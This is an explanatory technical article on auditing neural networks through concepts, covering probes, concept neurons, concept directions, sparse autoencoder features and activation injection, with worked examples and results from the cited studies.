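# Auditing neural networks by manipulating concepts: learned associations, biases and misclassifications

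## What a concept-level audit asks

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer through a long series of calculations whose details nobody wrote by hand. A concept-level audit examines those calculations using concepts, which are properties that people can name and label in examples, such as stripes, snow or a person's gender. The auditor picks a concept, changes the network's internal activity so that the network behaves as if the concept were present or absent, and records what else changes. Researchers use these audits to look for learned biases and to explain individual errors.

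Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, give a typical case in which a classifier labels a photograph of a zebra as an African hunting dog. The network may have missed the stripes because they were faint, or it may have relied on the background because the zebras in its training data stood in scenery that this photograph lacks. Their method, which searches for the concepts whose addition or removal would correct the label, attributes the error to the stripes.

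An auditor could reasonably have suspected the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds that suited them less and less, then tested 35 vision models on the images. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the best-matched and worst-matched scenes. When they removed the object and showed only the background, six representative models still predicted the missing object 13.3% of the time on average.

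The repair depends on which explanation is right. Abid and colleagues describe a pathologist whose slides differ in hue from the training images. He can adjust his images and keep the model. But a model that has learned to rely on the wrong cue may need retraining.

An auditor can put three questions to the network:

- Does concept A change the network's reading of concept B? (The reading of a concept is what the network's internal activity indicates about whether the concept is present.) Dry grass might make the network register stripes more readily. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, mention a less innocent link, between aprons and women.
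- Does concept A change the output? The auditor switches the stripes or the grass on or off and watches the label.
- Would correcting A have corrected this error? The auditor takes the one photograph that went wrong, restores the stripes that the network missed, and checks whether "zebra" comes out.

In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025) applied all three questions to a network that recognises one category of drawn trains. They found that a link between two concepts can run in only one direction. Making the network behave as if a train were empty nearly always switched off its reading of passenger cars, but making it behave as if a passenger car were present hardly ever switched off its reading of "empty train".

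Answering one question does not answer the others. A classifier may rely heavily on stripes in general, yet stripes may have nothing to do with a particular mistake if the network detected them and something else outweighed them.

### Layers, activations, probes and gradients

A network consists of layers of units. For each input, every unit outputs a number, called its activation, and the activations of one layer form a vector. An auditor can split the network at a chosen layer into a lower part *b*, which turns the input *x* into a vector *h* = *b*(*x*), and an upper part *t*, which turns *h* into the answer, so the whole network is *t*(*b*(*x*)). The upper part receives only *h*, not *x*, so an auditor can alter all the information it uses by changing *h*.

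To find out whether *h* carries a concept, researchers train a probe. They freeze the network, run labelled examples through it, collect the activation vectors, and fit a small classifier to separate examples with the concept from those without it. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and classifies the concept as present if the total is positive. Its weights also give a direction in activation space along which the concept becomes more evident. Abid and colleagues generally used 100 images with the concept and 100 without it, and dropped any concept whose probe scored below 70% on held-out images, which left 168 of their 170 concepts.

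For a given input, a gradient gives a slope for each activation, which is how fast the output would rise if that activation rose slightly. If the slope is 0.3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.003. Auditors use gradients to estimate a concept's influence and to search for a change in *h* that would alter the answer. The slopes are accurate only near the starting point, so the auditor has to make a large change and run the upper part of the network again to learn its effect.

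A probe shows what the lower part of the network has produced, but not what the upper part does with it. Forgetting this causes much confusion about probing results.

### Co-occurring, decodable, used, legitimate

A concept co-occurs with a label if the two tend to appear together in the data. It is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations. The network uses it if changing only the concept would change the output. It is legitimate if it is a proper basis for the answer. People often infer one of these properties from another, but a concept can have some without the others, as a hypothetical classifier shows.

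Suppose a network sorts photographs into "zebra" and "dog". Most of the zebras in its training data stand in dry grass, and most of the dogs on lawns. The zebras have upright manes. One picture agency supplied nearly all the zebra photographs and put a tiny watermark in the corner, which vanished when the developers shrank the images. Blur is equally common in both groups. The network computes a reading between 0 and 1 for stripes and another for dry grass, and answers "zebra" whenever

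2 × stripes + 2 × dry grass − 2.5

is above zero.

| Concept | Co-occurs with "zebra" | Decodable | Used | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dry grass | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Upright mane | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Watermark | yes | no | no | no |
| Blur | no | yes | no | no |

The network misclassifies two zebras as dogs. The first stands in dry grass and has faint stripes, which the network scores at 0.1, giving a total of −0.3. Correcting the stripe score to 1 raises the total to 1.5 and changes the answer to "zebra". The second stands on a lawn, and the network correctly scores its stripes at 1, but the total is still only −0.5. Correcting the stripe score can't fix this error because the network also requires dry grass.

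When concepts are correlated in the data, a probe can appear to detect one that is absent from the network's activations. In the invented photographs, a probe for the watermark would score well even though no trace of the watermark reaches the network, because stripes predict it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment on activations that lacked the probed concept. The probe's accuracy was about 50%, or chance level, when the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, and rose as the two became more correlated.

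The effect also appears in real language models. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained probes to read grammatical gender from models' representations of Spanish sentences. Accuracy was above 90% on ordinary text but fell to around 60%, near chance, once they added versions of the sentences with the gender swapped. Probes for deception in language models may likewise respond to high-stakes vocabulary or a villainous persona that merely accompanies deception, according to *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026).

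A concept may be present in a network's activations without affecting its answer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. Probes could still recover tense. For one type of network, their accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the same type was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Chance was 50%. Much of the information seems to come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a separate comparison, probes reached only 60 to 63% on networks that started with random word vectors.

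Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found in *What shapes feature representations?* that concepts can be decoded even from an untrained network. They showed an image network with random weights pictures of a large letter composed of small copies of another letter. Probes identified either letter with over 60% accuracy, against 4.3% by chance, although the network had no task yet for which it could use the letters. They also trained networks on images in which two properties, such as colour and shape, predicted the label equally well, and one of the two always ended up far more decodable than the other. The upright mane in the invented example is a milder case of a network neglecting a good cue.

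Recent work has not closed this gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, repeats the warning that later layers may never use what a probe finds. Bersch and colleagues describe errors that may have resulted from such unused information. They studied a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines evidence from them into a summary for the final decision. In some of its errors, many patches pointed to the right object. The right class was among the summary's top five candidates in 98.7% of these cases. It is still unknown why this evidence did not lead to the right answer.

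The direct way to establish whether a network uses a concept is to alter that concept in the activations and see whether the output changes. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls this causal probing. It tests what the network uses now, not what it could learn to use with further training. Researchers who have followed probing with such interventions have reached different conclusions. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the field, reports that one team concluded that probes can identify features the model uses, while another concluded that they do not always do so.

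No experiment on the network can settle whether a concept is legitimate. Some cases are fairly clear, such as the medical classifiers in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) that may misdiagnose a disease because they link it to a particular scanner. But researchers generally apply different standards. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) covers 287 papers, many of which combine several standards. In 44% of the 287, researchers object to correlations that fail on new data, in 36% to those that are irrelevant to the task, in 28% to those that do harm, and in 18% to those that a person would not rely on.

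The standards can give conflicting results for the same concept. Dry grass fails the test of new data because the invented network misclassifies zebras on lawns. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations, accepts that people use context too, and counts a feature as harmful when it can trigger a class by itself, without the object. Dry grass passes that test because the network gives an empty savannah a score of −0.5 and never classifies it as "zebra". An auditor who calls an association spurious should therefore name the standard used.

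### Changing the reading or changing the image

An auditor who suspects the stripes could paint darker ones onto the photograph. If the network still answers "dog", the auditor can't tell whether it detected the new stripes but gave them too little weight, or missed them as it missed the old ones. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite change the network's activations instead, because a network may still misread an image to which someone has added a passenger car. An edited image also shows one particular car, in one place and at one size. Their method, called injection, avoids both problems by setting the activations to values typical of images with a passenger car.

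Editing the input also has advantages. It tests the whole network, including the step in which it recognises the concept, and a careful edit changes little else. Amini and colleagues change the masculine *el programador talentoso* (the talented programmer) to the feminine *la programadora talentosa* and leave the rest of the sentence alone. They argue that it is often impossible to ensure that an internal change affects only the intended property. Lee and colleagues give an example from vision, where replacing "round" with "rectangular" throughout a network also disturbs "wheel" and "car". But some concepts cannot be edited cleanly in the input. The Spanish word for bridge, *puente*, is always masculine, so there is no feminine version to compare it with.

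Changing a network internally can also put it into a state that no real input would cause, and its behaviour in that state may reveal nothing about how it ordinarily works. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three widely used techniques pushed activations outside their natural range, and built a small network to show how this can mislead.

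In their example, four activations feed three units, each of which outputs zero unless its total is positive. The network outputs "A" if any unit is active and "B" otherwise. Real inputs of class A produce the activation vectors [1, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 1, 1, 0], and those of class B produce [0, 0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1, 1]. The third unit adds the first two activations and subtracts the other two, which gives 0 for class A and −1 or −2 for class B, so no real input activates it.

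An auditor who wants to turn B into A might add the difference between the two class averages, [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. The first class-B vector becomes [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5]. The third unit now totals 0.5, the other two stay inactive, and the answer flips to "A". This flip depends entirely on a unit that plays no part in recognising real examples, so it doesn't show how the network recognises A, even though it appears to. If the auditor moves the altered vector to the nearest blend of real class-A vectors, the third unit becomes inactive and the flip disappears.

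An audit can still be valid when its changes push activations outside their natural range. A change that doesn't affect later layers is harmless to most claims about the output. But a change with no visible effect in one context can alter the answer in another, and nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far their changes take the activations from the natural range and repeat the test in varied contexts. Abid and colleagues never add more of a concept than the strongest example in their data contains. This limit prevents them from adding unrealistic amounts of a concept such as stripes, but it doesn't guarantee that a real photograph would produce the same combination of activations.

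## Finding where a network represents a concept

An auditor who wants to change a concept inside a network must first find which part of the activations represents it. Researchers have looked in individual units, in directions that combine all the units of a layer, and in the features of sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that break activations down into parts.

### Concept neurons

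The simplest search looks for units whose activations differ between images with and without the concept. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite start with 200 images of each kind. The search returns a short list of units, called concept neurons, and the typical activation of each one for each kind of image.

They developed the method on the Explainable Abstract Trains Dataset (XTRAINS), a collection of computer-generated drawings of trains. Each drawing has labels for visual details, such as a reinforced car, which has two lines on each wall. The dataset also has logical rules that connect the details to categories of train:

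- A train with a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train.
- A train is empty if it has at least one empty wagon and nothing else apart from locomotives.
- A train is of type A if it is a war train or an empty train.
- A train with a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon is a mixed train.
- A long freight train is both long (two long wagons are enough, or three wagons of any length) and a freight train (two freight wagons are enough).

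Few datasets have rules like these, which let a researcher work out what an accurate network should answer if one detail changes. For example, a train with a passenger car and a loaded freight wagon is not type A, but adding a reinforced car makes it a war train and therefore type A.

The network in their main experiments recognises type A trains with about 99% accuracy and has roughly two million units. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite scored the units in three ways:

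- **Rank correlation.** They rank the images by the unit's activation and measure how closely the ranking follows the presence of the concept. A score of 0 means no relation. Since half the images share one label and half the other, even a unit that separates them perfectly scores only about 0.87.
- **Single-unit accuracy.** They fit a simple classifier that sees only this unit's activation, and count how many images it gets right. Guessing would give 0.5.
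- **Overlap of the distributions.** They estimate one curve, *f*₁, for how the unit's activations are distributed when the concept is present, and another, *f*₀, for when it is absent. The score is 1 − ∫ min(*f*₁(*x*), *f*₀(*x*)) d*x*, which is 0 if the curves coincide and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

The last two scores carry much the same information. If the curves cross only once, the best possible threshold has an accuracy of (1 + overlap score) / 2. The table gives the average for the 20 highest-scoring units for each concept.

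| Concept | Relevant to type A | Rank correlation | Accuracy | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | yes | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Passenger car | yes | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Reinforced car | yes | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| War train | yes | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Long wagon | no | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Open-roof car | no | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Long freight train | no | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
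| Mixed train | no | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

The network seems to have dedicated units for the concepts it needs and none for most of the others. It doesn't need to recognise mixed trains, yet the accuracy for "mixed train" is 84%, which would pass the 70% cut-off that Abid and colleagues used for their probes. The accuracy is probably this high because a mixed train must have a passenger car, so units that respond to passenger cars also pick out many mixed trains.

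The auditor still has to decide how high a unit's score must be for the unit to be selected. An earlier version of the work, *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2023), used fixed cut-offs of 0.85 for rank correlation, 0.95 for accuracy and 0.9 for overlap. These selected 9 to 22 units for each relevant concept and none for the irrelevant ones, including "mixed train". The later version sets aside 20% of the labelled images and lowers the cut-off step by step. At each step it checks whether changing the selected units produces the answers that the rules require, and it stops once 15 more units have brought no improvement. This selected 10 to 40 units per concept, most of them in the network's dense layers, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite chose the overlap score because it worked as well as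 accuracy when they injected concepts, while using an average of 16 units instead of 26.

Choosing the cut-off this way requires knowing the correct output after a change. Someone auditing a network for X-rays has no rules that determine this, so they must decide case by case what the output should be or use a fixed cut-off.

Single units also have limits. Several units may represent the same concept, and one unit may respond to several unrelated concepts (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*). If an auditor overlooks some of the units for stripes, later layers can still get information about stripes from them. If a unit for stripes also responds to fences, changing it affects how the network represents both.

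### Concept directions

A concept direction gives a weight to every unit in a layer instead of selecting a few. This suits a network that represents more concepts than it has units. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) explains that a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore store many concepts in one layer with little interference between them, which researchers call superposition.

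To construct a direction, the auditor trains the simplest kind of probe, a linear classifier, on labelled examples with and without the concept. Random images often serve as the examples without it. The classifier reports the concept as present if

*v* · *h* + *b* > 0

where *h* is the layer's activation vector, *v* holds the weights and *b* is the offset. The vectors for which this total is exactly zero form the boundary between "present" and "absent", which is a line if the layer has two units, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane if it has more. The vector *v* stands at right angles to the boundary, which makes it the boundary's normal vector. Moving *h* along *v* raises the total faster than moving it the same distance in any other direction. The auditor takes *v*, usually scaled to length 1, as the concept direction for that layer.

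Labelled examples rarely determine a single direction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on a layer's activations for 50 images with a concept and 50 without it. The layer had far more activations than there were training images. Those images were perfectly separable for all 148 concepts they tried, so many boundaries would have fitted, and different training algorithms produced clearly different ones.

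### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without any labels. Researchers run a large number of ordinary inputs through the network and collect the activation vectors from one layer. The autoencoder's first part, the encoder, converts each vector *h* into a list of feature strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative. The second part, the decoder, has a fixed vector *d* for each feature and tries to rebuild *h* as the sum *ĥ* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … plus an offset. In the standard version, training adjusts both parts to minimise

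‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The other term penalises explanations that use many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. The vectors *d*, which make up the dictionary, have a fixed length because otherwise training could reduce the penalty simply by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the vectors.

Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three features, with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation vector (3, 4) as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Both are exact, so training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower. A sparse autoencoder normally has more features than the layer has units, as here. Pahde and colleagues say the aim is for each feature to have one meaning, which individual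 units often lack.

The features are initially numbered, not named. To name one, researchers collect the inputs on which it is strongest, look for what they have in common, and check the proposed name on further examples. With labelled data, an auditor looking for stripes can compare each feature's strength on striped and unstriped images, much as in the search for concept neurons. The result is a dictionary of directions with provisional names and, for any input, a list of the features present.

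The dictionary may have no feature for the concept. Pahde and colleagues raise this problem for other methods that split activations into parts without using labels, and add that a person still has to inspect the parts to find the right one. This inspection can be an advantage. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers scrutinise directions found without labels because they have to work out what each one means, but seldom question a direction trained on images of horses and labelled "horse".

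### Why a good probe can give a bad direction

A probe only has to detect whether a concept is present. To inject the concept, the auditor needs the change in activations that the concept itself would cause, which can differ in direction from the probe even if the probe makes no mistakes.

Suppose a layer has two units. Let *s* be the strength of the stripes in an image and *d* the amount of dry grass, which is a distractor because the auditor is interested only in stripes. Unit 1 outputs *s* + *d* and unit 2 outputs *d*. The best classifier subtracts unit 2's output from unit 1's, which leaves exactly *s*, so its direction is (1, −1). But increasing *s* by 1 raises unit 1's output by 1 and leaves unit 2's unchanged, so the concept moves the activations along (1, 0).

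To raise the stripe reading by 1 along the classifier's direction, an auditor adds (0.5, −0.5) to the activations. Unit 2 encodes only grass, so the network now behaves as if the image had more stripes and less grass. If the output depends only on unit 2, this injection changes the output even though stripes have no effect on it.

Grass moves both units equally, along (1, 1). For grass not to affect the classifier's output, the weights must be perpendicular to (1, 1), whatever the concept's direction. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows that in linear models the distractor, here grass, largely determines the direction of the best weights.

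Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a direction based on correlation instead. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. Their method goes the other way and predicts each activation from the label, one unit at a time. If *t* is the label, the entry for unit *i* is

*vᵢ* = cov(*hᵢ*, *t*) / var(*t*)

For a label with two values, this points in the same direction as the average activation vector for inputs with the concept minus the average for inputs without it. Suppose grass is equally common in striped and unstriped images, and full stripes count as 1. The averages then differ by 1 for unit 1 and by 0 for unit 2, which gives the correct direction, (1, 0).

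Brain-imaging researchers correct classifier weights for the same reason. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* describes multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. If stripes and grass vary independently, each with variance 1, then unit 1 has variance 2, unit 2 has variance 1, and the covariance between the two units is 1. The multiplication turns the weights (1, −1) into (2 − 1, 1 − 1), which is again (1, 0).

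In real networks nobody knows the true direction in advance, but researchers can measure it for a concept that they insert themselves. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues hid a message in the data of skin images, brightened X-rays of hands, and printed timestamps on everyday photographs. They compared the average change in activations with each candidate direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In VGG-16, a widely used image network, correlation-based directions scored above 0.9 and classifier directions below 0.6. Heatmaps of where each direction responded did little to reveal this difference, because on all three datasets they highlighted the inserted change for every type of direction, including the poorly aligned ones.

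Pahde and colleagues found the same ranking in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 on three datasets, two with inserted changes and one of synthetic birds. The classifiers were still better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend correlation-based directions for changing a concept or measuring its influence, but suggest that classifiers may be better for detecting it. They also warn that a classifier's weights depend on the scale of the activations. If the activations that carry the concept are much larger than the others, the classifier needs only small weights for them, and its direction tilts away from the concept. Rescaling the activations beforehand helps, but researchers often skip this step.

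The correlation-based remedy works in the example because grass is unrelated to stripes. Suppose grass appears in 90% of the striped images and 10% of the others. The averages for the two groups then differ by 1.8 for unit 1 and 0.8 for unit 2. An auditor who injects stripes along (1.8, 0.8) adds 0.8 units of grass with every unit of stripes. This direction is 24 degrees from the correct one, compared with 45 degrees for the classifier's direction, which errs the opposite way by removing grass. If someone has thought to check for grass, the auditor can avoid the error by choosing labelled images in which grass is equally common with and without stripes.

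### Accurate probes that track something else

Photographs contain many such companions, and a probe can be accurate largely because of them. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues demonstrated this with ResNet50, a standard image network, and 148 kinds of object. For horses, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on further images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
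3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives, labelled as if they showed horses, from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which do contain horses.

The second probe trains only on images without horses. Yet across all the concepts, these false-positive probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms.

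The accuracy figures show convincingly that a probe can do well without the concept. The similarity between the two directions is harder to interpret. The ordinary probe selects the images used to train the second one, so the directions would probably be somewhat similar whatever the first probe had learned. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found more direct evidence by generating images to match each direction as closely as possible. The images for "car" contained vegetation and road, which became much fainter when the researchers subtracted the part of the car direction that it shared with its false-positive counterpart. The direction for "building" often responded to the upper corners of an image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

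They then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes that lacked the concept. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, barely better than guessing, and that of correlation-based directions fell from 80.4% to 53.5%. The most robust directions came from a method that uses outlines of the objects during training, so that the evidence for a horse has to come from the part of the image where the horse is. Their accuracy was lower on ordinary images, at 63.3%, but fell only to 59.0% on the altered ones. Some of the decline may have occurred because the composite images look strange, which could disturb the network's activations in other ways.

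These results measure detection, so they do not refute the case for correlation-based directions. In the two-unit example, (1, 0) is the right direction for adding stripes but a poor detector, because it responds to *s* + *d* and grass can therefore register as stripes. The danger for injection is that a correlation-based direction can also include features that tend to occur with the concept. Horses usually stand in pasture, so the average image with a horse also has more grass than the average image without one. More examples of the same kind do not help much, because one horse on a beach among 99 in pasture hardly shifts an average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to accommodate it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifier directions improved as they increased the training set from 10 to 250 examples, while the accuracy of correlation-based directions stayed about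 the same. They recommend correlation-based directions when examples are scarce.

The choice also mattered more in one experiment than in the other. Classifier and correlation-based directions were surprisingly similar for everyday objects in ResNet50, but they differed widely for the inserted timestamps and brightness changes in VGG-16. An auditor can't assume that either result will hold in another network.

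### Differences between layers, related concepts and positions

Even a direction that captures the concept well in one layer may mean something slightly different in another. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested this by taking the directions for one concept in two layers, *v*₁ and *v*₂. If *f* is the part of the network between those layers, the directions are consistent when

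*f*(*h* + *v*₁) = *f*(*h*) + *v*₂

for every input. In other words, adding the concept early and letting the network process it should have the same result as adding it later. The length of the difference between the two sides is the consistency error.

For stripes in a ResNet-50, the error was smaller than for random directions but clearly above zero, even when Nicolson and colleagues searched for the *v*₂ that would minimise it. They also proved that perfect consistency is possible only if *f* has a very unusual form, the sum of a linear function and a function with period *v*₁, so some error was to be expected. However, the ordinary directions were also less consistent than the best ones available, which suggests that each layer represents a somewhat different aspect of stripes. As a result, a concept can appear to favour a class in one layer and count against it in the next. Nicolson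 and colleagues recommend constructing directions in several layers and comparing the results.

Elements is a dataset of synthetic images for studying how concepts become entangled. Each image contains several objects, and researchers can control their colour, shape, texture and other properties. They trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, colour and shape were unrelated. In the second, all red objects were triangles, but triangles could also have other colours. In the third, all red objects were triangles and all triangles were red. The directions for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity in the first network and slight similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two directions trained separately for the same concept. Directions for mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarity. The direction for "red" therefore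 also represented "not blue" and "not green", so an auditor who injects red may also suppress blue.

Nicolson and colleagues suggest calculating the similarities between all the directions in an audit and checking whether they make sense. An unexpected similarity may come from either the network or the labelled examples, and this check does not show which.

A direction can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in an image, so each activation belongs to a position and a channel, with one channel per filter. Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of the part of *v* that belongs to each position and plot the lengths as a map. When they used examples with stripes only on the left, the lengths were large on the left and close to zero on the right, so the direction represented "stripes on the left". Such a direction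 can help an auditor find out whether a network treats the two sides differently, but it is misleading if the auditor wanted stripes in general. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues prevent the problem by giving each channel the same weight at all positions. This raised the accuracy of their ordinary probes slightly, from 82.9% to 84.8%, and from 55.1% to 57.1% on images with replaced backgrounds.

Nicolson and colleagues applied all three checks to a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. They constructed directions for medical concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, and for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which are possible sources of bias. Their work followed an earlier study of skin cancer diagnosis that had used concept directions in a single layer.

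The probes for medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate when the examples without the concept were random images. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%. But with these images, the direction for "regular blood vessels" was more similar to the one for "irregular blood vessels" than to that of any other concept, probably because both probes were trained against the same set of images. The similarity disappeared with random images. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical directions was good enough to interpret the network.

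Probes for the three possible biases were 80 to 90% accurate. In the earlier layers, the direction for dark corners was strongest in the corners, but the direction for dark borders was strongest only along the top edge. When Nicolson and colleagues randomly flipped the example images, these probes became more accurate, but the map for dark borders remained lopsided. This suggests that the network itself represents a border at the top differently from one at the bottom.

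## Switching a concept on or off inside the network

An auditor who has found the units, direction or feature that represents a concept can then change it. The method depends on which of these represents the concept, but the auditor always replaces the activation vector *h* with a changed vector *h*′, and the later layers compute the answer from *h*′.

### Four operations

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite inject a concept by overwriting the activations of its concept neurons. For each concept neuron *i*, they calculate the median activation *mᵢ* over the labelled images that contain the concept. They then set

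*h*′*ᵢ* = *mᵢ*

and leave the other units alone. To inject the absence of the concept, they use the medians for images without it. There is no strength to choose, because the labelled images determine the values. The method assumes that one typical value per unit can represent the concept in every image. They also tried the most common value instead of the median, and values calculated with the help of a probe. With units selected by overlap score, the network gave the expected answer in 98.0% of tests with medians, 97.3% with the most common values and 89.7% with the probe's values.

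An auditor who has a concept direction *v* can add a multiple of it:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. Adding the same amount to every image preserves the differences between them, so an image with fainter stripes than another still has fainter stripes afterwards. This method assumes that the concept shifts the activations in the same way for every input.

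The auditor has to choose α. If *v* is the average activation vector with the concept minus the average without it, then α = 1 adds one typical difference. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) used values from 0.1 to 5 to include both weak and exaggerated changes. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied the strength of a feature by as much as 15. If *v* has length 1, the auditor can instead set α = *m* − *v* · *h*, where *m* is a target for the reading *v* · *h*, such as the average reading for images with the concept. The activations then change little for images that already show the concept strongly.

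Setting the target to zero removes the concept by projection:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

For example, if *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *h* = (5, 0), then *v* · *h* = 3 and *h*′ = (3.2, −2.4). The new vector is at right angles to *v*, so a probe with direction *v* gives the same result for every input after projection. Projection assumes that the whole concept lies along *v* and that zero is a normal reading. If images without stripes usually have a reading of 2, then 2 would be a better target than zero. Projection has no α to choose, but the auditor may have to decide how many directions to remove.

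With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor computes the feature strengths, sets the chosen strength *fⱼ* to zero and rebuilds the activations:

*h*′ = *ĥ* − *fⱼdⱼ*

Here *ĥ* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *h*, and *dⱼ* is the feature's vector. Removing the concept by zeroing the feature assumes that the feature is active whenever the concept is present and that no other feature carries the concept. Using *ĥ* in place of *h* also introduces reconstruction error, because *ĥ* only approximates *h*. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) accounts for this error by comparing the result with a baseline in which the autoencoder rebuilds the activations without zeroing anything. To inject the concept, an auditor can raise *fⱼ* to a value typical of inputs that contain the concept.

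### A test with known answers

To find out whether injection works, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite needed cases in which they knew what the network should answer afterwards. The logical rules of the trains dataset supplied them. For each of four concepts, they assembled four sets of test images. With "reinforced car" as the concept, the sets include cases like these:

- Adding the concept should leave the answer unchanged. A train of loaded freight wagons is not type A, and a reinforced car doesn't make it a war train because it has no passenger car.
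- Adding the concept should change the answer. A train with a passenger car and a loaded freight wagon becomes type A.
- Removing the concept should leave the answer unchanged. A loaded freight train with a reinforced car but no passenger car is not type A with or without the reinforcement.
- Removing the concept should change the answer. A war train without its reinforced car is no longer type A.

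The table shows how often the network gave the expected answer, averaged over five runs.

| Concept | Units changed | Added, no change expected | Added, change expected | Removed, no change expected | Removed, change expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Passenger car | 21 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| Reinforced car | 18 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
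| War train | 11 | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

The test needs to include trains whose answer should stay the same, because they are the only way to detect changes that have nothing to do with the concept. An injection that reversed every answer would score 100% on the trains whose answer was expected to change, and one that pushed every train towards type A would succeed whenever type A was the expected new answer.

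The task's rules give the correct answer for every altered train, but the network may have learned something slightly different. An unexpected answer may therefore mean that the injection failed, or that it worked and exposed a flaw in the network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute the lower scores for passenger cars to such a flaw, since the network had not fully learned how passenger cars relate to empty trains.

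The number of units changed also matters. For "empty train", changing between 13 and 26 units worked best. When the researchers selected too few, the answer often stayed the same when it should have changed, presumably because the units left out still carried the original information. When they selected too many, they also overwrote units that had little to do with the concept, and performance fell. The best range differed between concepts.

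The method needs little labelled data. With about 60 images, including those used to choose the cut-off, the network gave the expected answer in more than 90% of tests, and performance stopped improving at around 300 images. The researchers chose the cut-off using the expected answers, but it also worked on new trains in the test images.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite repeated the test on photographs of German traffic signs. They trained a VGG network to distinguish four classes: "road closed", other prohibitory signs, the end of all restrictions and the end of a specific restriction. The network was 99% accurate. Adding a black symbol to a "road closed" sign should turn it into another prohibitory sign, and adding a black band should turn it into a sign for the end of all restrictions. Across the four test sets, the network gave the expected answer in 91.4 to 99.3% of cases for the symbol and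 94.7 to 100% for the band. Adding the symbol required changing 148 units and adding the band required changing 43, perhaps because prohibitory signs carry many different symbols.

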